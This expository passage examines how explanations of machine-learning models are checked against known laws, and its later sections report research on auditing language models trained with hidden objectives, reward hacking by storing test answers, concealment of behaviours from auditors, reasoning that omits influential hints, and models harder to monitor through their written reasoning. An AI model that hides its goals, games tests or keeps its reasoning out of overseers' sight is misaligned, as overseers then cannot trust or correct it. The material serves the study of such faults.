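Even a perfectly faithful explanation can lead to a false alarm. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start from a simple example. The outcome $y$ equals a signal $z$, which is either +1 or −1. One sensor records the signal plus noise, and another records only the noise:

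$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta.$$

The best predictor is the difference,

$$x_1 - x_2 = z + \eta - \eta = z,$$

which is always right. But $x_2$ is independent of the outcome, and a model that saw only $x_2$ could do no better than guess. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, because it suppresses the noise in another input.

The noise in the two sensors doesn't have to be identical. Let it have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best guess at the noise in $x_1$, given the noise in $x_2$, is $(c s_1/s_2)\,x_2$, so the best linear predictor is proportional to

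$$x_1 - \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,x_2.$$

Subtracting the guess reduces the noise variance from $s_1^2$ to $s_1^2(1-c^2)$. If $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, the error rate falls from about 13% to 3%. The weight on $x_2$ is −1.01, slightly larger in magnitude than the weight on the only informative input.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure rises with age in healthy people too, so a good model uses age to judge whether a patient's reading is unusual. A doctor who knows that the disease does not depend on age would see a high importance score for age and might reject a model that is working properly.

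Wilming and colleagues calculated that gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME and several other popular methods all give $x_2$ a nonzero score when the noise is correlated. The usual tests of faithfulness do too, because removing $x_2$ makes the predictions worse. Haufe and colleagues regard this as a failure of the methods and conclude that experts can't straightforwardly use such scores to validate a model. But the scores describe the model correctly, because it does compute $x_1 - x_2$. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes importance as influence on the model's decision from importance as a statistical relation to the outcome. A law check that treats the two as the same will give wrong verdicts even with a perfect explanation method.

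Haufe and colleagues also question whether one should say that a model "uses" a suppressor. The answer depends on what one changes. If someone changes only the age in the patient's record, the prediction changes. If the patient actually gets older, blood pressure rises as well, and in the ideal case the two effects on the prediction cancel out.

One method that Wilming and colleagues examined does give $x_2$ a score of zero, because it uses the covariance between each input and the model's output, and here $x_2$ is unrelated to the output $z$. However, this method would be a poor choice for the falling-body check. Mass varies with the predicted fall time in those data even if the model uses only height, so mass would get a nonzero score and the sound model would fail the check.

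Editing an input can't distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut either, because the prediction responds to both. A better test is to train a model on the suspicious input alone, since it will do better than chance if the input is a shortcut but not if it is a pure suppressor. The chest X-ray networks trained without the lungs did much better than chance, so the remaining image contained more than suppressors. But an input can play both roles, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that separating them requires causal knowledge that the model and its data don't supply.

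Relying on a suppressor isn't always safe. If somebody moves the second sensor, for example, its noise may become independent of the first's. If both sensors are equally noisy, $x_1 - x_2$ then has twice the noise variance of $x_1$ alone. The failed check, although a false alarm under the training conditions, would have been a useful warning about the new ones.

### Laws that many wrong models satisfy

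A law usually rules out some wrong models but not others. If the only requirement is that mass has no effect on fall time, a model passes even if it predicts two seconds for every drop. Ross and colleagues found that several classifiers with qualitatively different decision rules could be trained on the same data.

How much a pass is worth depends on how often unsound models would also pass. Suppose that half of all candidate models are unsound and that 90% of the sound ones pass the check:

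| Share of unsound models that pass | Chance that a model is unsound after passing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 90% | 50% |

These numbers are invented, but the first row could describe a check on location, and the second a comparison with thousands of exact gradients. In the last row, the check provides no evidence because sound and unsound models pass equally often.

The share of faulty networks that a check catches also depends on the kind of fault. A check on lung location may catch nearly every network that relies on side markers but almost none that rely on the scanner's noise. If a team has already cropped the edges off its X-rays, it has removed many of the faults the check could find, so a pass is weaker evidence that the network is sound.

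### Training a model to pass

Developers can also use the law to improve the model. Ross and colleagues did this by penalising a network's gradients with respect to inputs that an expert had marked as irrelevant. In simplified form, such a network minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{irrelevant}} \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2.$$

They report that their networks generalised much better when conditions differed from those in training. In the falling-body case, penalising the gradient for mass would select the correct model from the family that fits the data, because only that model has a zero gradient for mass.

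But the penalty only discourages nonzero gradients with respect to mass at the training masses. If impact speed is among the inputs, the network can switch from mass to speed. In principle, it could even keep using mass, through a function that is flat at each training mass and rises between them, so that all the measured gradients are zero.

Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, trained classifiers on X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection together with outlines of the lungs. A second network learned to tell the classifier's heat maps from the true lung outlines, and the classifier learned to fool it while still predicting the diagnosis. For one widely used design, DenseNet-121, the results were:

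| Measure | Ordinary training | Training on heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.898 | 0.926 |
| Share of the heat map outside the lungs | 32.5% | 27.0% |
| Predictions that change when the image is rotated slightly | 11.8% | 9.8% |

All nine designs tested improved on all three measures, but more than a quarter of the heat map remained outside the lungs even after the networks were trained specifically to move it inside. In some misclassified images, the network had relied on too small a part of the lungs.

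The drop from 32.5% to 27.0% shows that the training worked, but it doesn't show that the network relies less on shortcuts, since the heat map was itself the training target. Batchuluun and colleagues define the problem as predictions that change when the surroundings of the lungs change, but the only measure of this they report is the share of the heat map outside the lungs. The higher F1 score is more independent evidence, but the test images came from the same collection as the training images, where shortcuts would still work. The team also added altered copies of images to the smaller classes before splitting the data, so copies of one X-ray may have ended up in both the training and test sets.

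PINNs have the same problem when developers judge them by the residual they were trained to minimise. Training on a law teaches unsound models to pass the check too, which moves it towards the last row of the table of invented numbers. The check becomes useful again if it uses something that training didn't, such as X-rays from another hospital or images with the side markers swapped. Some researchers may prefer to give up the check for a better model, which seems reasonable if they have another way to test the model.

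### Deferring decisions that contradict physics

*Explanation-Based Runtime Verification for Trustworthy ML-driven Optical Networks* (Ayoub, Natalino and colleagues, 2026) applies a law check to individual decisions instead of whole models. Its classifier predicts whether a lightpath, a route for a signal through optical fibres, will deliver acceptable quality. The most harmful error is approving a bad lightpath. Signals degrade over long distances, so a long path shouldn't count in favour of approval.

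Their system first picks out the most uncertain predictions. It computes SHAP scores for these and looks at the four inputs with the largest scores. It accepts the decision only if it passes two rules:

- The physics rule requires at least one of path length, number of fibre sections and signal format to be among the four, and unusually high values of these must not support approval.
- The coherence rule requires the four scores to add up to a positive number for an approval and a negative number for a refusal.

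Otherwise the system defers the decision to a person or a cautious fallback. Ayoub and colleagues compared this with deferring every uncertain prediction. They report only percentage changes, but one can roughly reconstruct the numbers of decisions in a test set of 9,000. The table shows the results when the system inspected the most uncertain 2%:

| Dataset and method | Deferred | Bad approvals caught | Wrong refusals caught | Correct decisions deferred |
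|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, explanation rules | 50 | 17 | 0 | 33 |
| 1, all uncertain predictions | 185 | 17 | 19 | 149 |
| 2, explanation rules | 70 | 19 | 0 | 51 |
| 2, all uncertain predictions | 184 | 19 | 42 | 123 |

The explanation rules caught about as many bad approvals as the simpler method with far fewer deferrals, which is valuable if bad approvals are the main concern. They caught none of the wrong refusals. On the second dataset, 27% of the decisions they deferred were errors, compared with 33% for the simpler method.

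The reconstruction also suggests that physics contributed little. Deferring every uncertain approval and accepting every uncertain refusal, without using any explanations, would produce nearly the same numbers. SHAP's completeness property can account for this, because it makes the scores of all inputs add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Most lightpaths in the data are good, so the average is high, and a borderline prediction lies below it. Its scores must therefore add up to a negative number, and the largest four usually will too. A negative sum contradicts an approval and agrees with a refusal, whatever the scores show about path length.

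The match didn't hold on the first dataset when the system inspected 5% of predictions, where it accepted most of the uncertain approvals, perhaps because many of the additional ones were close to the average. Ayoub and colleagues call their system a proof of concept. They didn't test the physics rule separately or compare the system with simply deferring uncertain approvals. Either experiment would show whether the law check adds anything.

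### Does agreement with known science earn trust?

Gambhir and colleagues consider agreement with existing knowledge central to science. They call a model explainable if researchers can connect what it has learned to what they know about the field, and they argue that nobody can claim a discovery without this connection. In their view, trust depends more on interpretability, which means researchers can follow how the model reaches its output. They also conjecture that any model with real predictive value must be at least partly interpretable or explainable.

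In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that a model's good predictions and a faithful explanation showing that it relies on some feature don't establish that the feature matters in nature. Researchers often draw that conclusion, but Oh and Jin point out that reliability compares predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither compares how the model works with how nature works, so the conclusion wouldn't follow even if both were perfect.

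The mass-only model is a clear example. It correctly predicts every drop that follows the pattern, and its gradient describes the model exactly, but heavier bodies do not take longer to fall.

Oh and Jin allow the weaker conclusion that the model suggests a possible mechanism. Even this conclusion requires outside support, such as established theory, evidence from similar systems whose workings are known, or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. Their argument is compatible with law checks, which bring in some of this outside knowledge, but it counts against using a successful check as evidence for claims that the law doesn't cover.

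The two positions are therefore easier to reconcile than they may seem. Passing a check that most unsound models would fail is a good reason to trust a model's predictions more under similar conditions. How far this trust extends to the model's other features depends on whether a fault in those features would also have made the model fail the check.

The match with the known Pacific feedback makes it less likely that the El Niño network relies on a crude shortcut, but it is weak evidence that the network's link to the Atlantic is sound. Climate scientists could test that link more directly by cooling the tropical North Atlantic in a physics-based simulation and seeing whether the Pacific warms.

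## Language models and other settings without known laws

Climate scientists can check a network against a simulation built on known equations, but nobody has such equations for persuasion. If a model predicts how persuasive people will find an essay, and its attributions highlight statistics, long sentences and the word "therefore", researchers can't use a known law to check whether these are good reasons.

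There is no independent reference for checking explanations of a model that judges whether an essay is persuasive. A radiologist can outline the lungs without looking at the model, but readers who mark what persuaded them may disagree with each other, and they may be wrong about what persuaded them. It is also unclear which variables an explanation should use. An essay has words, arguments and a tone, which are harder to define than the height and mass of a falling body, and the force of an argument depends partly on what the reader already believed. Attributions usually score words because the model receives words, which doesn't show that persuasion works word by word.

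A model's reasons are hardest to judge when they are unfamiliar. If an essay-scoring model relies on sentence rhythm, it may have found something true about readers that writing teachers overlooked, or it may have picked up a quirk of the people who rated the training essays. Anyone who knows anatomy would immediately suspect a model that relies on a printed letter on an X-ray, but no known law provides a similar check for sentence rhythm.

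Whether a model should use a feature can also depend on the model's purpose, as with asthma in the pneumonia model. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites classifiers of film reviews that largely ignored the rest of the text if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The rating is strong evidence of the reviewer's opinion, so it is a shortcut only if the developers want a model that can infer the opinion from the prose, for example because other reviews have no ratings.

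### Asking people for the reasons

Without a known law, researchers can instead measure how well a model's attributions match a human rationale, the words that a person marks as justifying a label. But Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a model can reach the same answer as people from other cues, such as subtle grammatical habits that correlate with the label. A good match therefore shows that the explanation is plausible, but doesn't show that it is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

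Agreement with a domain law has this weakness too, but disagreement with a law is more informative. If a faithful attribution falls on a hospital tag, that is evidence against the model, because the tag is not part of the patient's anatomy. But a model may have a good reason of its own when its faithful attribution differs from what readers marked in an essay.

### Planting words that decide the label

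Researchers can also create a known answer by planting a shortcut, as with the chest X-rays. Bastings and colleagues did this because attribution methods gave such different results on text. In one film review, one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, two gave it the lowest, and a fourth gave it a middling score. A developer could not have used these results to tell whether the classifier relied on actors' names.

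The team enlarged three collections of texts by 20% with copies that contained invented words. In these copies, the invented words determined the label by one of three rules:

- a single word gives the label;
- a word gives the label only if a second word is also present;
- the order of two words gives the label.

Two checks confirmed that the models used the planted words. Models trained on the enlarged collections classified at least 99.7% of new texts with planted words correctly, while models trained on the original collections were right on 50%. The researchers then measured precision, the share of the top-scoring words that belonged to the shortcut. They counted the top word for the first rule and the top two for the others. The table shows some results for long film reviews. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text in sequence, and BERT is an early transformer.

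| Method | LSTM: single word | LSTM: second word needed | LSTM: order | BERT: single word | BERT: second word needed | BERT: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
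| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The first two rows use the same gradients. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so each word has one gradient per number, and the researcher has to combine these into one score. Taking the length of the gradient vector works well for BERT, but taking the mean works badly, presumably because positive and negative values cancel. The method of combining gradients, which many users would regard as a technicality, can therefore determine whether they find the shortcut.

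The best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM on two-word rules, and a perfect score on the single-word rule didn't carry over to the harder rules. Bastings and colleagues recommend choosing a method by planting the suspected type of shortcut in the type of model being used and testing which methods find it. They tested only shortcuts that highlighting could show. If a model relied on a grammatical pattern at a certain position, for example, a person would struggle to recognise it from a dozen highlighted words.

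### Labels decided by coin toss

A planted feature provides a known correct explanation only if the model has to use that feature. Zhou and colleagues found that one earlier benchmark did not meet this condition. In it, networks had to tell dogs from birds in pictures whose backgrounds matched the label. A network could classify these pictures accurately from the background alone or from the animal alone, so nobody could say which one an explanation should highlight.

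They avoided the problem by weakening the original features. They kept each image's label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, which limits the expected accuracy of a model that uses only the original image to $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, the original image is useless. They then altered the images in one class, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network with 95% accuracy must be using the alteration, because the chance of guessing at least 190 of 200 labels correctly is

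$$\sum_{n=190}^{200}\binom{200}{n}\,0.5^{200} \approx 10^{-44}.$$

They trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species in this way, and 70% exceeded 95% accuracy. All of the attribution should then have fallen on the region where the alteration could appear. SHAP did best of five methods, but on average it placed only 69% of its attribution in that region, which covered 40% of the image. The methods also detected a watermark more easily than its absence, although a network can use either. Attribution to an empty corner can therefore be correct if the network recognises the other class by the missing watermark.

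For text, the team gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in one class and "a" in the other. The networks were more than 97% accurate, but articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 10.3% of the attention weight, averaged over 11 training runs. Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone, did much better. In nearly every case, they selected the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of the review depended on the label, one of the two rationale model designs often selected useless articles and missed useful ones.

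Zhou and colleagues advise developers to test their explanation method on a model that must use a known feature before they explain the real model. This "dry run" can rule out a bad method, but it can't identify the shortcuts in real data. Serena Booth, one of the researchers, told MIT News that these could include things people can't perceive, such as an image's resolution (*How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*).

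### Ignoring features that were meant to matter

The coin tosses guarantee that a network uses something in the altered region, but it may not use the whole region. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on artificial images whose labels depended on objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images using only the objects at the edge. A faithful explanation would leave out the centre, so a benchmark that required explanations to include both would give it a lower score.

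The two-word rules may have a similar problem. In the test with planted words, every text contained both words. If the rule was that one word gives the label when a second is present, a model could score 100% by using only the first word. A faithful method could then achieve a precision of at most 0.5. Bastings and colleagues made this less likely by also putting single planted words into some ordinary training texts, where they didn't affect the label, but the two accuracy checks don't rule it out.

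Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to set the weights by hand, as other researchers later did for molecules. Their network finds the most common of several colours by counting pixels. To recognise a whole number $N$, it computes

$$I_N(x) = \max\bigl(0,\ I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\bigr),$$

where $I_{>i}(x)$ is 1 for whole numbers above $i$ and 0 otherwise. For $N = 127$, an input of 127 gives 1 − 0 = 1, while 130 gives 1 − 1 = 0. A pixel has the right colour if its red, green and blue values all match, so the network adds the three results, subtracts 2 and sets negative values to zero. Every pixel of a counted colour then matters equally.

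DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, highlighted the correct pixels but gave some neighbouring pixels of nearly the same colour scores of opposite sign. The researchers also added units that respond erratically to colours outside the design, to imitate a trained network's behaviour on unfamiliar input. With these units added, testing faithfulness by changing high-scoring pixels became unreliable.

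Nobody can set the weights of a large language model by hand, so this approach tests explanation methods on much simpler networks. A method that fails on those networks is suspect elsewhere, but Zhang and colleagues accept that passing doesn't prove a method works in general.

### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

An honesty check has to establish why an assistant gives true answers, not just find a word that decides a label. The assistant might report what it internally represents as true, or it might have learned which answers evaluators reward. Its answers can be the same in both cases until the evaluators stop checking. Researchers have therefore trained language models to have a hidden objective or habit and tested whether auditors can identify it. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found the hidden objective of a model that exploited flaws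 in its reward. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that also uncovered a model's hidden goal.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test much broader. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, covering 14 behaviours. These include flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing programs that pass the given tests by storing the expected answers. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the models not to disclose it.

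The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated a model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess matched. The agent could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. The table shows success rates over all 56 models, with 16 attempts per model.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
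|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied openings from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of the chat, with varied openings | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with varied openings | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools worked without looking inside the model. Tools that looked inside helped on the easiest group of models, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but hurt performance on models trained more strongly against disclosure. Honesty steering produced false alarms because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these up.

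Finding evidence was also easier than interpreting it. For the model that stored test answers, one internal tool highlighted features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles instead of checking for stored answers. Physicists can compare a wrong force law with the correct formula, whereas the auditor has to think of a hypothesis before checking it.

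The success rates may also be somewhat inflated, because ten guesses are enough to list many familiar faults, and the 14 behaviours include flattery and self-promotion. To decide whether an unknown model is sound, an auditor would need to know how many of the other nine guesses looked equally convincing.

### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that learned the behaviours from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure, and 22.2% for models that learned them from conversations and had the stronger training. In the second group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The behaviours were the same in both groups, so the way they were planted made a large difference. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which way best imitates the problems of future models.

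Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural faults. A short, narrow round of training changes a small and fairly readable part of the model, while a natural fault might be spread throughout it. Somebody also described each planted behaviour in a sentence before training began. A natural shortcut may have no such description, as in the orbit network whose force predictions fitted no sensible formula.

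Some tools also need a copy of the model from before a behaviour was planted. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron of an altered model with the same neuron in the original, which helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. If a fault arises during the original training, there may be no sound earlier version to compare with.

### Adding 36 and 59

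Language models also do tasks with exact rules. Arithmetic problems have correct answers, a chess position has a fixed set of legal moves, and a program either returns the right output or doesn't. These local laws make it easy to expose some right answers that were reached for the wrong reasons. For example, a program that returns stored answers instead of computing them will usually fail on a new input.

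Researchers have also used arithmetic to compare a model's internal method with a correct algorithm. Students learn to add 36 and 59 by computing 6 + 9 = 15, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the addition inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two parallel calculations. One put the sum at roughly 92, the other used the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, 5, and the two results combined to give 95.

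This method works if the estimate is close enough, though it isn't the one taught in school. Sums that end in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is closest to the right one. An estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. An estimate of 89 would give 85, so the method's accuracy depends on the rough calculation. Different methods can give the answer that the rules of arithmetic require, just as Kepler's and Newton's methods both give the correct orbit.

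When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1. This description was plausible and mathematically correct, so it would have passed a check against a textbook, but it wasn't faithful to how the model had computed the answer.

### Consistency without a correct answer

Another approach compares a model's answers with each other. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency, which often requires no outside source of correct answers. A researcher chooses a relation $R$ between two inputs and a relation $S$ that should then hold between the outputs, and scores each pair by

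$$\phi = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S \text{ holds or } R \text{ does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } R \text{ holds and } S \text{ does not.} \end{cases}$$

In a test for sycophancy, $R$ could mean that two questions differ only in the opinion the user expresses, and $S$ that the answers have the same meaning. For the essay model, $R$ could mean that two essays differ only in the author's name, and $S$ that they get the same score.

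Somebody still has to decide that the name on an essay shouldn't matter. That rule is reasonable if the model grades writing. If the model predicts how real readers will react, a famous name may well make an essay more persuasive, and the rule would then produce a false alarm. The relation therefore acts as a small domain law, and whoever proposes it has to defend it, although a rule about names is far easier to agree on than a theory of persuasion.

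A model can also pass a consistency check with bad reasons, for example by scoring essays only by length or giving them all the same score. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that such degenerate solutions are possible and propose combining consistency training with ordinary objectives. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made sycophancy worse.

They would extend the idea to a model's descriptions of itself. For orbits, they suggest asking a model to state the rule behind its predictions and checking whether the rule reproduces them. This is a useful test of faithfulness, but a model can pass it by stating the wrong law. The mass-only model of falling bodies would pass by stating $\hat t = \sqrt{20m/g}$, which reproduces its predictions exactly.

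### Does written reasoning reveal the cues?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning mentions the cues that influenced the answer, researchers can ask a model the same question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer when the hint is added, the hint probably caused the change. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that, in such cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

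Pres and colleagues describe a test in the other direction, in which researchers change a factor in the question that the reasoning presents as decisive, then check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. This can expose a stated reason that had no effect, but not a reason that was omitted. To find an omitted reason, researchers have to think of it first, as the X-ray researchers had to think of the hospital tag. Neither test shows whether the reasons are good. An assistant that wrote "I agree because the user seems upset" might be reporting its reason faithfully, even though it is a poor reason to agree.

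Written reasoning should be more informative when a model can't solve the problem without writing out the steps, but that advantage may be shrinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has also found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The written reasoning may still be accurate, but it can leave out more of the computation.

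### Reading the activations instead

This is one reason Anthropic wants tools that inspect a model's activations directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to turn an activation into a text description and another to rebuild the activation from the text. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Auditing agents with these descriptions also did better than agents without them at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

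A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but it doesn't guarantee that the words have their usual meaning. Training could produce a private code between the two models that reads like sensible English. Because training doesn't directly reward faithfulness, the researchers checked their audit findings with independent methods. Those checks are stronger evidence than how convincing the descriptions sound.

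In December 2026, Lindsey said that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that his team at Anthropic had shifted towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text was working better, and Anthropic was already using such tools in its monitoring, but they weren't reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering. Researchers can trace how a model adds two-digit numbers and compare the result with an algorithm, but they are far from doing the same for honesty.

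### Measuring readers instead of consulting a law

Most of the steps in a law check don't require a law. A team with an essay model could:

1. write down which features should and shouldn't matter before looking at any explanation;
2. plant a similar feature in a copy of the model and confirm that the explanation method finds it;
3. explain the real model and list any unexpected features it seems to rely on;
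4. edit those features in real essays to confirm that the predictions change.

After these steps, the team would have good evidence of what the model relies on, but it would still lack a reference for what the model ought to rely on. For persuasion, an experiment can supply part of that reference. Suppose the model responds strongly to statistics. The team could randomly give some readers an essay with a statistic and others the same essay without it, then count how many in each group change their minds. If 30% do with the statistic and 27% do without it, the statistic adds 3 percentage points. A model that predicts an increase of 12 points is right about the direction of the effect but predicts four times its actual size.

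The measured effect serves as a reference sensitivity. The team can also test an unfamiliar reason, such as sentence rhythm, by varying it in the same way and seeing whether readers respond. But each feature needs its own experiment, while an adjoint model covers every input at once. The result may also not hold for other readers or topics. Adding a statistic makes the essay longer, so the team would need to control for length.

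Researchers can't run the same experiment on honesty. They can check whether an assistant's answers are true, but true answers don't establish that it is honest, and false ones may be mistakes. To test honesty, they would have to compare each answer with what the model internally represents as true, and any measurement of that is itself an explanation that may not be faithful. Training a model to give false answers that contradict its own knowledge is probably the closest available substitute, but it has the same limits as other planted behaviours.
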